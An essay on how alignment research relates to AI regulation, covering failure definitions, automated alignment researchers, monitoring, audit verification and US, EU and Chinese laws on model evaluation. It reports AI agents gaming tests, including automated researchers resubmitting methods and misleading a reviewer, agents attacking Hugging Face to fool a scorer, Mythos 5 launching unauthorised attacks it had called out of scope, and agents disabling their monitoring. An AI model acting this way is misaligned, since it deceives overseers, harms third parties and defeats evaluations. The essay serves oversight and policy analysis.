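Alignment researchers have had more success with narrower definitions. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines ten failures by specific behaviour. Deception, for example, means stating under pressure something the model knows to be false. Power seeking means covertly acquiring resources, or taking harmful actions, for an advantage the model does not need. Reward hacking means exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

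These three failures all bear on loss of control, but they differ from one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer, which is closer to reward hacking than to power seeking. A developer that had defined loss of control only as power seeking might not have tested for this behavior. Definitions of the common failures are now precise enough to build tests on, but Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to justify one.

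### Measuring it

Alignment researchers measure these tendencies with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and with simulated interactions. Petri, an open-source tool, tests a model in adversarial scenarios that last several turns and scores its behavior. Another method, which Anthropic calls abstractive red-teaming, searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model depart from its intended character.

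Measurement has improved since the 2024 survey, at least for common failures. Chen and colleagues had three to five benchmarks for each of the ten failures they studied, plus another they held back as a check. The existence of these benchmarks does not establish whether their results are reliable enough to carry legal consequences.

Alignment research covers groups of agents less thoroughly than individual agents. Anthropic reports that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents do. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues had already listed the evaluation of interacting agents as an open problem. The attack on Hugging Face spread among agents that could send one another messages. A developer that tests its agents only one at a time could therefore underestimate the risk it has a duty to assess.

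### Changing the model

If a model scores badly on the measurements, the developer can train it further. By 2026 researchers had begun to automate this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that reduces safety failures in language models with minimal human intervention. The failures included political bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

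Chen and colleagues published a larger study in August 2026. For each of the ten failures, AI agents first surveyed the research literature. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the automated researcher trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The automated researchers could build on one another's findings but could not use benchmark data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

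The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results for each failure with a geometric mean, so that a method could not make up for failing one benchmark by doing well on the others. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

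According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on the benchmark that Chen and colleagues had held out. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in nearly all the Petri audits.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the automated score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost may matter more for compliance. An automated researcher cost about $4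 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid the humans $150 an hour.

In a further experiment, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures combined, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence than the results on small models, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score.

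A regulator could reasonably conclude that developers can now repair some failures on demand. If a test showed that a model was unusually sycophantic, its developer could comply with an order to reduce the problem within weeks. An order to eliminate it might still be impossible to meet, since even the best result in the study left 4% of the gap open. The regulator would also have to choose the test carefully. When the automated researchers optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others, so if a law named a single benchmark, developers could comply with a repair that worked only on that benchmark.

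The case for extending this conclusion to loss of control is much weaker. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, though a version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The method relies on feedback that is fast and takes few resources. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, in which case checking each attempted repair would require a long run. They also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

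The automated researchers were not fully trustworthy either. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping random variation would raise the score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

### Monitoring it in use

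The safeguards against cheating in this study are an example of monitoring. One monitor read each method's code before it ran. Another later scanned the full record of each automated researcher's actions and written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed anything suspicious. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts at misbehaviour still tend to appear in its reasoning. It warns that future models' attempts might not.

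Kolt and colleagues are more sceptical of written reasoning as evidence. They report that methods for explaining AI systems, including this kind of monitoring, are often unreliable and fail to capture the reasons for an output. Monitoring is already useful against a model that makes little effort to hide what it is doing, which is how Chen and colleagues describe their automated researchers. But a model that people can no longer control might try much harder to hide it.

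The developer also has to respond when a monitor finds something. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues discuss five kinds of response: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, disabling some of its capabilities, forbidding some uses, and shutting it down. Shutting a model down can disrupt every service that depends on it, so they call for ways to limit the disruption. Such methods could make it easier for a government to issue a legal order to stop a model and for the developer to obey it. These methods would not have helped OpenAI in June 2026, when its monitoring tool raised an alert and staff decided that the run could continue.

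### Giving evidence to an outsider

Suppose that an independent auditor tests a model and is satisfied with it. The public still has no direct way to tell whether the developer is running the model that the auditor tested. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues list this as an open problem and describe a possible solution that uses secure hardware:

1. The developer loads the complete system onto computers with protected areas that can certify which program they are running.
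2. The auditor tests the system there. If the auditor is satisfied, the computers issue a certificate that identifies the exact version tested, and a public register stores it.
3. A user who later receives an answer from the system can ask for a certificate with it and compare the two. If the developer has changed anything, they will not match.

The scheme would prove that the model is the same without revealing how it works. But developers update their systems often, perhaps more often than auditors can test them, and each update would make the old certificate useless. All testing and use would have to happen on the secure computers, which would take much more computing power. It is also unclear how well the scheme would prevent an auditor from stealing the model.

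An alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove a statement about its model without disclosing anything else. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues report that these proofs also need too much computation to be practical for large models without further advances. Marino and Lane (2026) write in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that the broader problem of verifying information about a system without direct access to it was still open.

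Proving that the public is using the same model an auditor tested depends on cryptography and hardware, so alignment research has little to contribute to the proof itself. But it does determine how useful the proof is, because a certificate that a model is the one tested for power seeking gives little assurance about power seeking if the test was poor.

### AI systems designed to obey the law

In the steps so far, the law applies to the developer, and alignment research helps the developer comply. Legal alignment, the approach that Kolt and colleagues survey, would also use law to decide how the AI system itself should behave. They describe three ways of doing this:

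- **Legal rules.** A system could follow the rules that would apply to a person in its position. An agent writing an advertisement would avoid fraudulent claims, even if the law of fraud did not technically apply to it.
- **Legal interpretation.** Courts have methods for applying vague wording to new situations. A system could use similar methods to interpret an instruction such as "uphold fairness".
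- **Legal structures.** The law of agency says when an employee must ask for clarification and when they may delegate a task. Developers could adapt those rules for AI agents that hand work to other agents.

Law-following AI, O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal from the previous section, is a demanding way to use legal rules. As Hernandez Delgado summarises it, an agent may pursue its user's interests only within the law and must refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues want to avoid "AI henchmen", systems that serve their users even when an instruction is illegal. Since some customers might prefer a henchman, developers might not build law-following systems unless the state requires it. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require certification before anyone deploys an agent for high-risk uses, particularly in government.

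This is one of the clearer cases in which alignment and regulation are complements. The certificate means little unless developers know how to make an agent obey the law, and requiring it gives them more reason to use that knowledge.

Existing criminal law could help define loss of control. For example, breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in many countries, so developers would not need to invent a rule against it. But criminal law covers only part of the problem, since a model could resist correction by its own developer without committing any obvious crime.

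The research is also at an early stage. Kolt and colleagues say that current AI systems are not generally designed to comply with the law, and that most evaluations measure how well systems perform legal tasks. Few measure whether an agent obeys the law while doing other work. Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark that would measure this and also test for agents that comply in some contexts but not in others.

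Kolt and colleagues argue for keeping regulation alongside legal alignment mainly because legal alignment does not settle who is liable. A developer might carefully train an agent to obey the law and still release one that defrauds somebody. The victim then needs a person or company to claim against, and regulation and tort law provide one. Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" for safe and ethical AI and say it should complement other approaches to alignment.

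### Compliance that needs no alignment research

Much of what laws require of developers has little to do with how a model behaves. A developer can protect its models from theft, keep records and report incidents without knowing how to align them. Many open problems in technical AI governance, such as verifying where a chip is located or making hardware that reveals tampering, don't require alignment research either. Progress on them depends on computer security, cryptography and engineering.

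This objection is correct for security. A law that requires developers to protect their models from theft has almost the same value however good alignment research is. Better alignment might even make the law slightly less valuable, if a well-aligned model did less harm after being stolen.

Alignment research can help developers comply with reporting and record-keeping rules. A developer can store every action its agents take, but someone still has to find the entries that matter. Chen and colleagues had to check 1,601 records for cheating, each too long for their monitor to read at once, and they relied on a monitoring method from earlier safety research. Without such methods, a developer could keep complete records and still fail to report an incident it never noticed.

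Marino and Lane argue that people will not be able to keep AI systems compliant by hand, because the systems are too complex and change too often. They propose software with an "Inspector" that checks whether a system complies with the law and a "Mechanic" that repairs it if it does not. Some repairs would be clerical, such as correcting documentation, while others would alter the model, for example by retraining it to remove a bias. The automated researchers in Anthropic's study are an early version of a Mechanic for ten kinds of failure, though they took hours or days to make repairs that Marino and Lane hope will be almost immediate.

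A developer can even meet the duty to reduce the risk of loss of control without changing the model. It can keep the model away from the internet, limit what the model may do, or decline to release it. These measures make the model much less useful to the developer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that isolation can fail. Alignment research adds a way to reduce the risk while the model remains in use, which is worth more to a developer when the law is stricter about risk.

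## Which laws and bills require developers to evaluate alignment?

Suppose a developer runs a new AI agent through 100 tests before release, and in three of them the agent switches off the software that monitors it. Under a duty to disclose, the developer would have to publish or report that result but could still decide whether to release the agent. A duty to pass would forbid the release until the agent did better. To enforce a duty to pass, someone has to choose a pass mark, the level a model must reach before its developer may release it, use it internally or train it further.

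How far alignment and regulation are complements depends partly on whether developers must disclose evaluation results or pass the evaluation. Better alignment saves a developer some embarrassment if the law requires disclosure, but it may determine whether the developer can sell its product if the law requires a pass. However, a duty to pass is a performance standard, and developers may be unable to meet it.

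Laws also differ in whether they require developers to test an AI agent's capabilities (for example, whether it can switch off its monitoring when told to), its alignment (whether it does so unprompted), or the safeguards around it (whether anything else would catch it doing so).

### State laws that require disclosure

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says it mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Under the statute, the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it uses outside assessors. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

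SB 53 covers alignment only indirectly. Its list of catastrophic risks includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, and the framework it requires must address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. A developer can hardly assess either risk well without testing what the model tends to do, but the statute doesn't specify such a test. The thresholds it requires concern capabilities, so a developer could test whether a model is able to evade oversight without testing whether it is inclined to.

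SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results before releasing a new model. The summary might include the three bad runs in the example, but the developer could still release the agent. The law also prohibits the developer from violating its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The release would violate SB 53 if the developer had promised in its framework to hold back any model that disabled its monitoring. It would probably comply if the framework did not mention monitoring, so developers have a reason to promise little.

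Incident reporting rules come closer to addressing alignment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft. Under the state laws, a critical safety incident includes a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. The federal draft left this out, but it was broader in that it did not require an incident to cause actual harm.

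California's version of the deception rule does not apply when the deception happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A developer that catches a model deceiving it in such a test therefore does not have to report the incident, and the public would learn of it only from the developer's own summary. The exception is sensible in one way, because developers would run fewer of these tests if they had to report every deception they found. But it also gives the least legal effect to the results of these tests, which are the best evidence about a model's tendencies.

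SB 53 also counts loss of control as a critical safety incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported that the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone, so it probably fell outside this part of the definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have required models to meet a safety standard, though a vague one, but amendments negotiated by the governor removed it from the final law.

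Illinois' SB 315 adds independent compliance audits, which Tam says will take place every year from 2028. A compliance auditor checks whether the developer did what the law requires, so a developer could pass with a badly aligned model if it had followed its procedures and disclosed the results.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a wider consensus on requiring developers to publish and follow safety frameworks. This consensus is easier to reach because it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model has to be.

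California passed two further laws in 2026 on independent assessment of AI. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both. Neither law appears to require frontier developers to hire these assessors, since mandatory independent oversight is among the new powers Newsom's administration asked for in November.

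### A pass mark written by the developer

The EU's AI Act goes further than the state laws. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations has systemic risk.

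Article 55 does not mention alignment, but one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, lists problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice provides most of the detail. Loss of control is one of its four mandatory risks, and the causes it lists include misalignment, deception and resistance to being shut down or modified.

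Under the Code, signatories should consider propensities such as power-seeking and collusion with other AI models, similar to the list Shevlane and colleagues proposed for alignment evaluations. Of the instruments already in use in Europe and the United States, the Code comes closest to an explicit call for an alignment evaluation.

Signatories still have some discretion over what they evaluate. They must run evaluations that are at least state of the art to examine a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Because of the "and/or", a signatory could argue that capability tests were enough for a particular risk. That argument would be weak for loss of control, which depends heavily on what a model tends to do, but the text does not rule it out.

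The provider runs the evaluations and must normally also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find an evaluator after a proper search.

What happens after a bad result depends on criteria that the provider wrote. The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider defines tiers of risk in measurable terms. For the four main risks, it must define them by the model's capabilities and may add propensities.
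2. It decides what level of risk in each tier is acceptable, allowing a safety margin.
3. It evaluates the model and compares the results with the tiers.
4. It goes ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or hold it back, and then assess the risk again.

The developer must pass this evaluation but designs it itself. The criteria for passing must refer to capabilities, but they don't have to refer to alignment. If a tier were defined as "able to disable its own monitoring", the agent in the example would count as dangerous after disabling the software in a single run. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards made the remaining risk acceptable, which it could do without making the agent any less inclined to disable the software.

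The Commission limits this freedom. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties, and it can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider could therefore meet its own lenient criteria and still face an order. The Commission has not published a pass mark for alignment, so the outcome would depend on its judgement of the evidence.

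### Approval case by case

Several bills in the US Congress would have officials make decisions about individual models. The narrowest is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and after substantial modifications. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.

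The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This reverses the burden of proof Russell wants, because a model could reach the public before officials understood it.

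Based on MeriTalk's description, this bill does not require an alignment evaluation. The NSA might have nothing to recommend for an agent that often disables its monitoring but has only modest cyber skills. For a very capable model, research on making it refuse dangerous requests would help a developer pass if the NSA accepted better safeguards, but better alignment would make no difference if the NSA insisted on removing the capability.

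Unlike the American AI Security Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would bar developers from releasing any advanced model until it is approved. Independent verification organisations would do the testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the bill's approach as a full licensing regime.

Hashim and colleagues add that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, though the written terms of the two differ widely. MeriTalk reports that the president's executive order of 2 June sets up voluntary access to models for up to 30 days and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. Developers may be treating the voluntary review as if they needed its approval, but a later administration could not rely on that practice in court to require approval.

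A regulator can license models without publishing a pass mark. Officials can then refuse a licence because of a failure that no benchmark covers, which is useful when new failures keep appearing. But developers cannot tell in advance how well aligned a model has to be, so alignment researchers have no target to work towards. Discretion also makes it easier for an official to approve a doubtful model under political pressure, because there is no published standard to cite against approval.

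The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, gives officials the least to decide. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of the Great American AI Act, turned into a bill within seven weeks. Obernolte lists its duties as model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with more required of larger developers.

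The Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The July text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This phrase applies to the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards. A developer could therefore have acceptable mitigation even if its model often tried to disable the monitoring, as long as something else reliably caught the attempts.

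The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says this power extends to development and internal use. Three bad runs in a hundred would probably not meet that standard, so the power is better suited to an emergency like the Hugging Face attack than to a worrying evaluation result.

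Trahan published a revised outline of the bill on 19 November. The original would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. The revision would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that the revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Hashim and colleagues say the revision still sets no binding federal safety standards.

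Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. A regulator would have to test for that ability to know which systems the ban covered. This would be a capability evaluation, so a developer could not escape the ban by showing that its model always accepts shutdown.

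### Standards written by government

Two proposals would have a government write safety standards that models or developers must meet. One is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same short name, which would have the standards agency NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models.) In a statement published with Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the only Republican of the three, said companies should show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use.

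Hashim and colleagues consider the discussion draft the strongest of the three main federal bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, limit how fast capabilities grow.

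A safety standard under this draft could include a pass mark for alignment. For example, CAISI might decide that an agent may disable its monitoring in no more than 1% of runs. The agent with three bad runs in a hundred would exceed that limit, but the standard would also have to state how many runs a developer needs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, so 100 would not be enough. The draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, leaves such choices to the regulator.

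It would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Misalignment would then cost developers money without the regulator having to define a passing score. Liability would also cover failures that nobody anticipated, which a regulator cannot write a standard for, though a developer could pay damages only up to the value of its assets.

Hashim and colleagues say the draft's biggest problem is timing. Emergency halting orders would be available almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

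The other proposal is California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which Newsom unveiled on 18 November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the emergency services office and four outside experts. Random Lengths News reports that, under the proposal, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

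According to Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, state-licensed evaluators would have full access to the people and information they needed, and the state would see their unredacted findings. Companies would have to prove that they complied. If a company could not, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. This resembles the burden of proof that Russell and others have argued for, but the developer would have to prove that it met the state's standards, which is easier than proving that a model is safe.

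Part of the plan would, in effect, require an alignment evaluation. Each company would need a tested plan for shutting down its models in an emergency. It would have to look for ways the shutdown could fail, including the model resisting it or copying itself elsewhere, and an independent evaluator would check the shutdown plan. A company cannot do this properly without testing how a model behaves when someone tries to turn it off. But the company would pass if its safeguards made the shutdown work, so a model that always tried to resist and always failed might satisfy the rule.

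Other recommendations would strengthen existing duties. Companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and the deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to two. The state could order an immediate shutdown if danger was imminent and the company was not already acting. It could also cap the share of a company's computing power used for AI research done by AI systems.

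Wiblin supports the plan but says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth, and that companies might challenge the law on grounds of free speech, due process or California's power to regulate beyond its borders. The shortage of evaluators also affects MONITOR and FRONTIER, because both rely on independent organisations. Gottheimer adds that such organisations lack the security clearances they would need to replace government reviews. His objection is strongest for weapons capabilities, where the tests may draw on classified knowledge. A private evaluator does not need classified knowledge to test whether an agent disables its monitoring, though it does need skill and good access to the model.

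### China and South Korea

China has used numerical pass marks for the behaviour of AI models since at least 2024. That year, its national cybersecurity standards committee issued *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document for companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public. A company had to test its model on at least 1,000 questions sampled from a larger bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

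These tests measure what a model tends to do, so they are alignment evaluations in a broad sense. They cover political content that the government forbids as well as discrimination and other harms, so they are a clear case of a state deciding whose intentions count. They do not test for loss of control, and the approach would be hard to extend to it. A chatbot could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, but an agent that escaped oversight at that rate would be unsafe to use. China's example does show that a state can set numerical standards for a model's behaviour when a tester can judge each answer on its own.

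South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the laws in California and New York. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and report the results to the government. The Act does not specify an alignment evaluation or a passing score.

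### Where the pass marks stand

None of the twelve European and American instruments in the table below appears to set a pass mark for alignment. The Code of Practice requires developers to set their own pass marks but lets them leave out alignment. MONITOR would let officials refuse a model without applying a pass mark. Only the SAFE AI Act draft and California's report would have a government write binding standards, and either government could write them about capabilities or safeguards rather than alignment.

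Legislators have a good reason to leave numerical standards out of a statute. Tests change quickly, and the automated researchers in Anthropic's study showed how easily a repair can fit one benchmark and fail on others. An agency can update its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. But an agency can also postpone setting a standard, and the duty to meet it has no effect until it is set.

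For now, then, alignment research helps developers comply mainly by improving what they measure and disclose. The stronger kind of complementarity, in which a developer must align a model before it can sell it, depends on standards that do not yet exist. California and Congress may change this in 2027, at different speeds:

- **California.** The legislature returns on 7 December 2026. Wiblin notes that a law passed in the ordinary way next year would take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it immediate with a two-thirds vote, or pass it by simple majority in a special session and wait about three months after the session ends. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed the plans for standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown.
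- **Congress.** Democrats won both houses in November, but Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Wiblin thinks the votes to override a veto are not there yet. The administration relies on voluntary measures such as the White House Accord, although its "SI Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

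Part of the industry now also supports requiring developers to pass evaluations. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei's outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October much weaker than FRONTIER.

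| Instrument | What must be assessed | Who assesses it | What a bad result triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks, through model evaluation | Provider; the Commission can also evaluate | Duty to reduce the risk; possible fine, restriction or recall | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Capabilities, propensities and safeguards for four named risks, including loss of control | Provider, normally with independent evaluators | Provider may not proceed until it judges the risk acceptable | In use; signing is voluntary |
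| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk, including evasion of control; safeguards | Developer, which must disclose any use of outsiders | Disclosure, plus whatever the developer's own framework promises | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Safety and risk of AI models | Independent verification organisations | No release ban reported | Enacted; agencies preparing to apply it |
| California AB 1405 | Compliance with state law | Registered auditors | No release ban reported | Enacted; agencies preparing to apply it |
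| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk, much as in SB 53 | Developer | Disclosure | Enacted; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk; the developer's compliance | Developer, with independent auditors | Disclosure; no release ban reported | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |
| SAFE AI Act | Whether models meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Discussion draft |
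| MONITOR Act | Safety of advanced models before release | Independent verification organisations | No approval, so no release | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards | Licensed independent organisations | Suspension or restriction if catastrophe is imminent | Proposed; outline published in November |
| American AI Security Act | Dangerous cyber and weapons capabilities | National Security Agency | Developer must generally carry out recommendations before release | Introduced 10 November |
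| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Compliance with state standards; whether shutdown works | Evaluators licensed by the state | Court can make further development conditional; state can order a shutdown in an emergency | Recommendations only |

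## Are alignment evaluations reliable enough to carry legal consequences?

A regulator that blocks a model because of a test result may have to defend the decision in court. If it approves a model, it may have to defend the approval after an accident. Either way, it needs to know four things about the test:

- **Validity.** Whether the test measures the tendency that the law tries to limit.
- **Repeatability.** Whether another tester following the same procedure would get about the same result.
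- **Error rates.** How often the test passes a model that falls short of the standard, and how often it fails a model that meets it.
- **Resistance to gaming.** Whether a developer, or the model itself, could get a better result without the model becoming any safer.

Even capability evaluations are hard to make valid. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A security company had helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design, but a router error let the models skip part of the attack, which may make them look more skilled than they are. A similar error in an alignment evaluation could be worse, because it could change whether the model had broken a rule at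 all.

Asking a model what it would do is the easiest way to test its tendencies, but its answers can be a poor guide to its behaviour. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target uses.

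Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the moment before that attack in a simulation. They made up to 16 edits to the model's summary of its earlier work to indicate that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause harm.

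A regulator that tested agents only by questioning them would therefore miss much of the behaviour it was looking for. China's 1,000-question test has less of this problem because a chatbot's answers are the behaviour China wants to regulate.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a law allows an agent to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 runs. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a failure rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean runs to make this chance 5% or less:

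(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Equivalently, after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs.

A model that barely met this standard would still fail about 100 times in a million tasks. That rate may be acceptable if each failure is an unwanted email, but not if each is a break-in at another company.

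The table shows the chance of passing if the regulator requires 30,000 runs and allows no failures.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Expected failures in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | Less than 0.01% | 333 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% | 33 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% | 1 |

This test rarely passes a bad model, but it rejects about a quarter of models that are ten times safer than the law requires. A regulator could make it fairer by requiring about 47,000 runs and allowing one failure. Bad models would be no more likely to pass, and the safer models, which fail once in 100,000 runs on average, would pass about 92% of the time.

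Repeated attempts would undermine either version. A model exactly at the legal limit has a 5% chance of passing, so a developer who could submit it 14 times would have a better than even chance of at least one pass. Some of the automated researchers in Anthropic's study cheated in this way. To prevent this, a regulator would have to count every attempt, including those made before the official test.

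Completing enough runs is a practical problem when testing agents, because they may work on one task for many hours. Help Net Security reports that the newer of the two OpenAI models took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run on AISI's simulated network. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million, which a frontier developer could afford.

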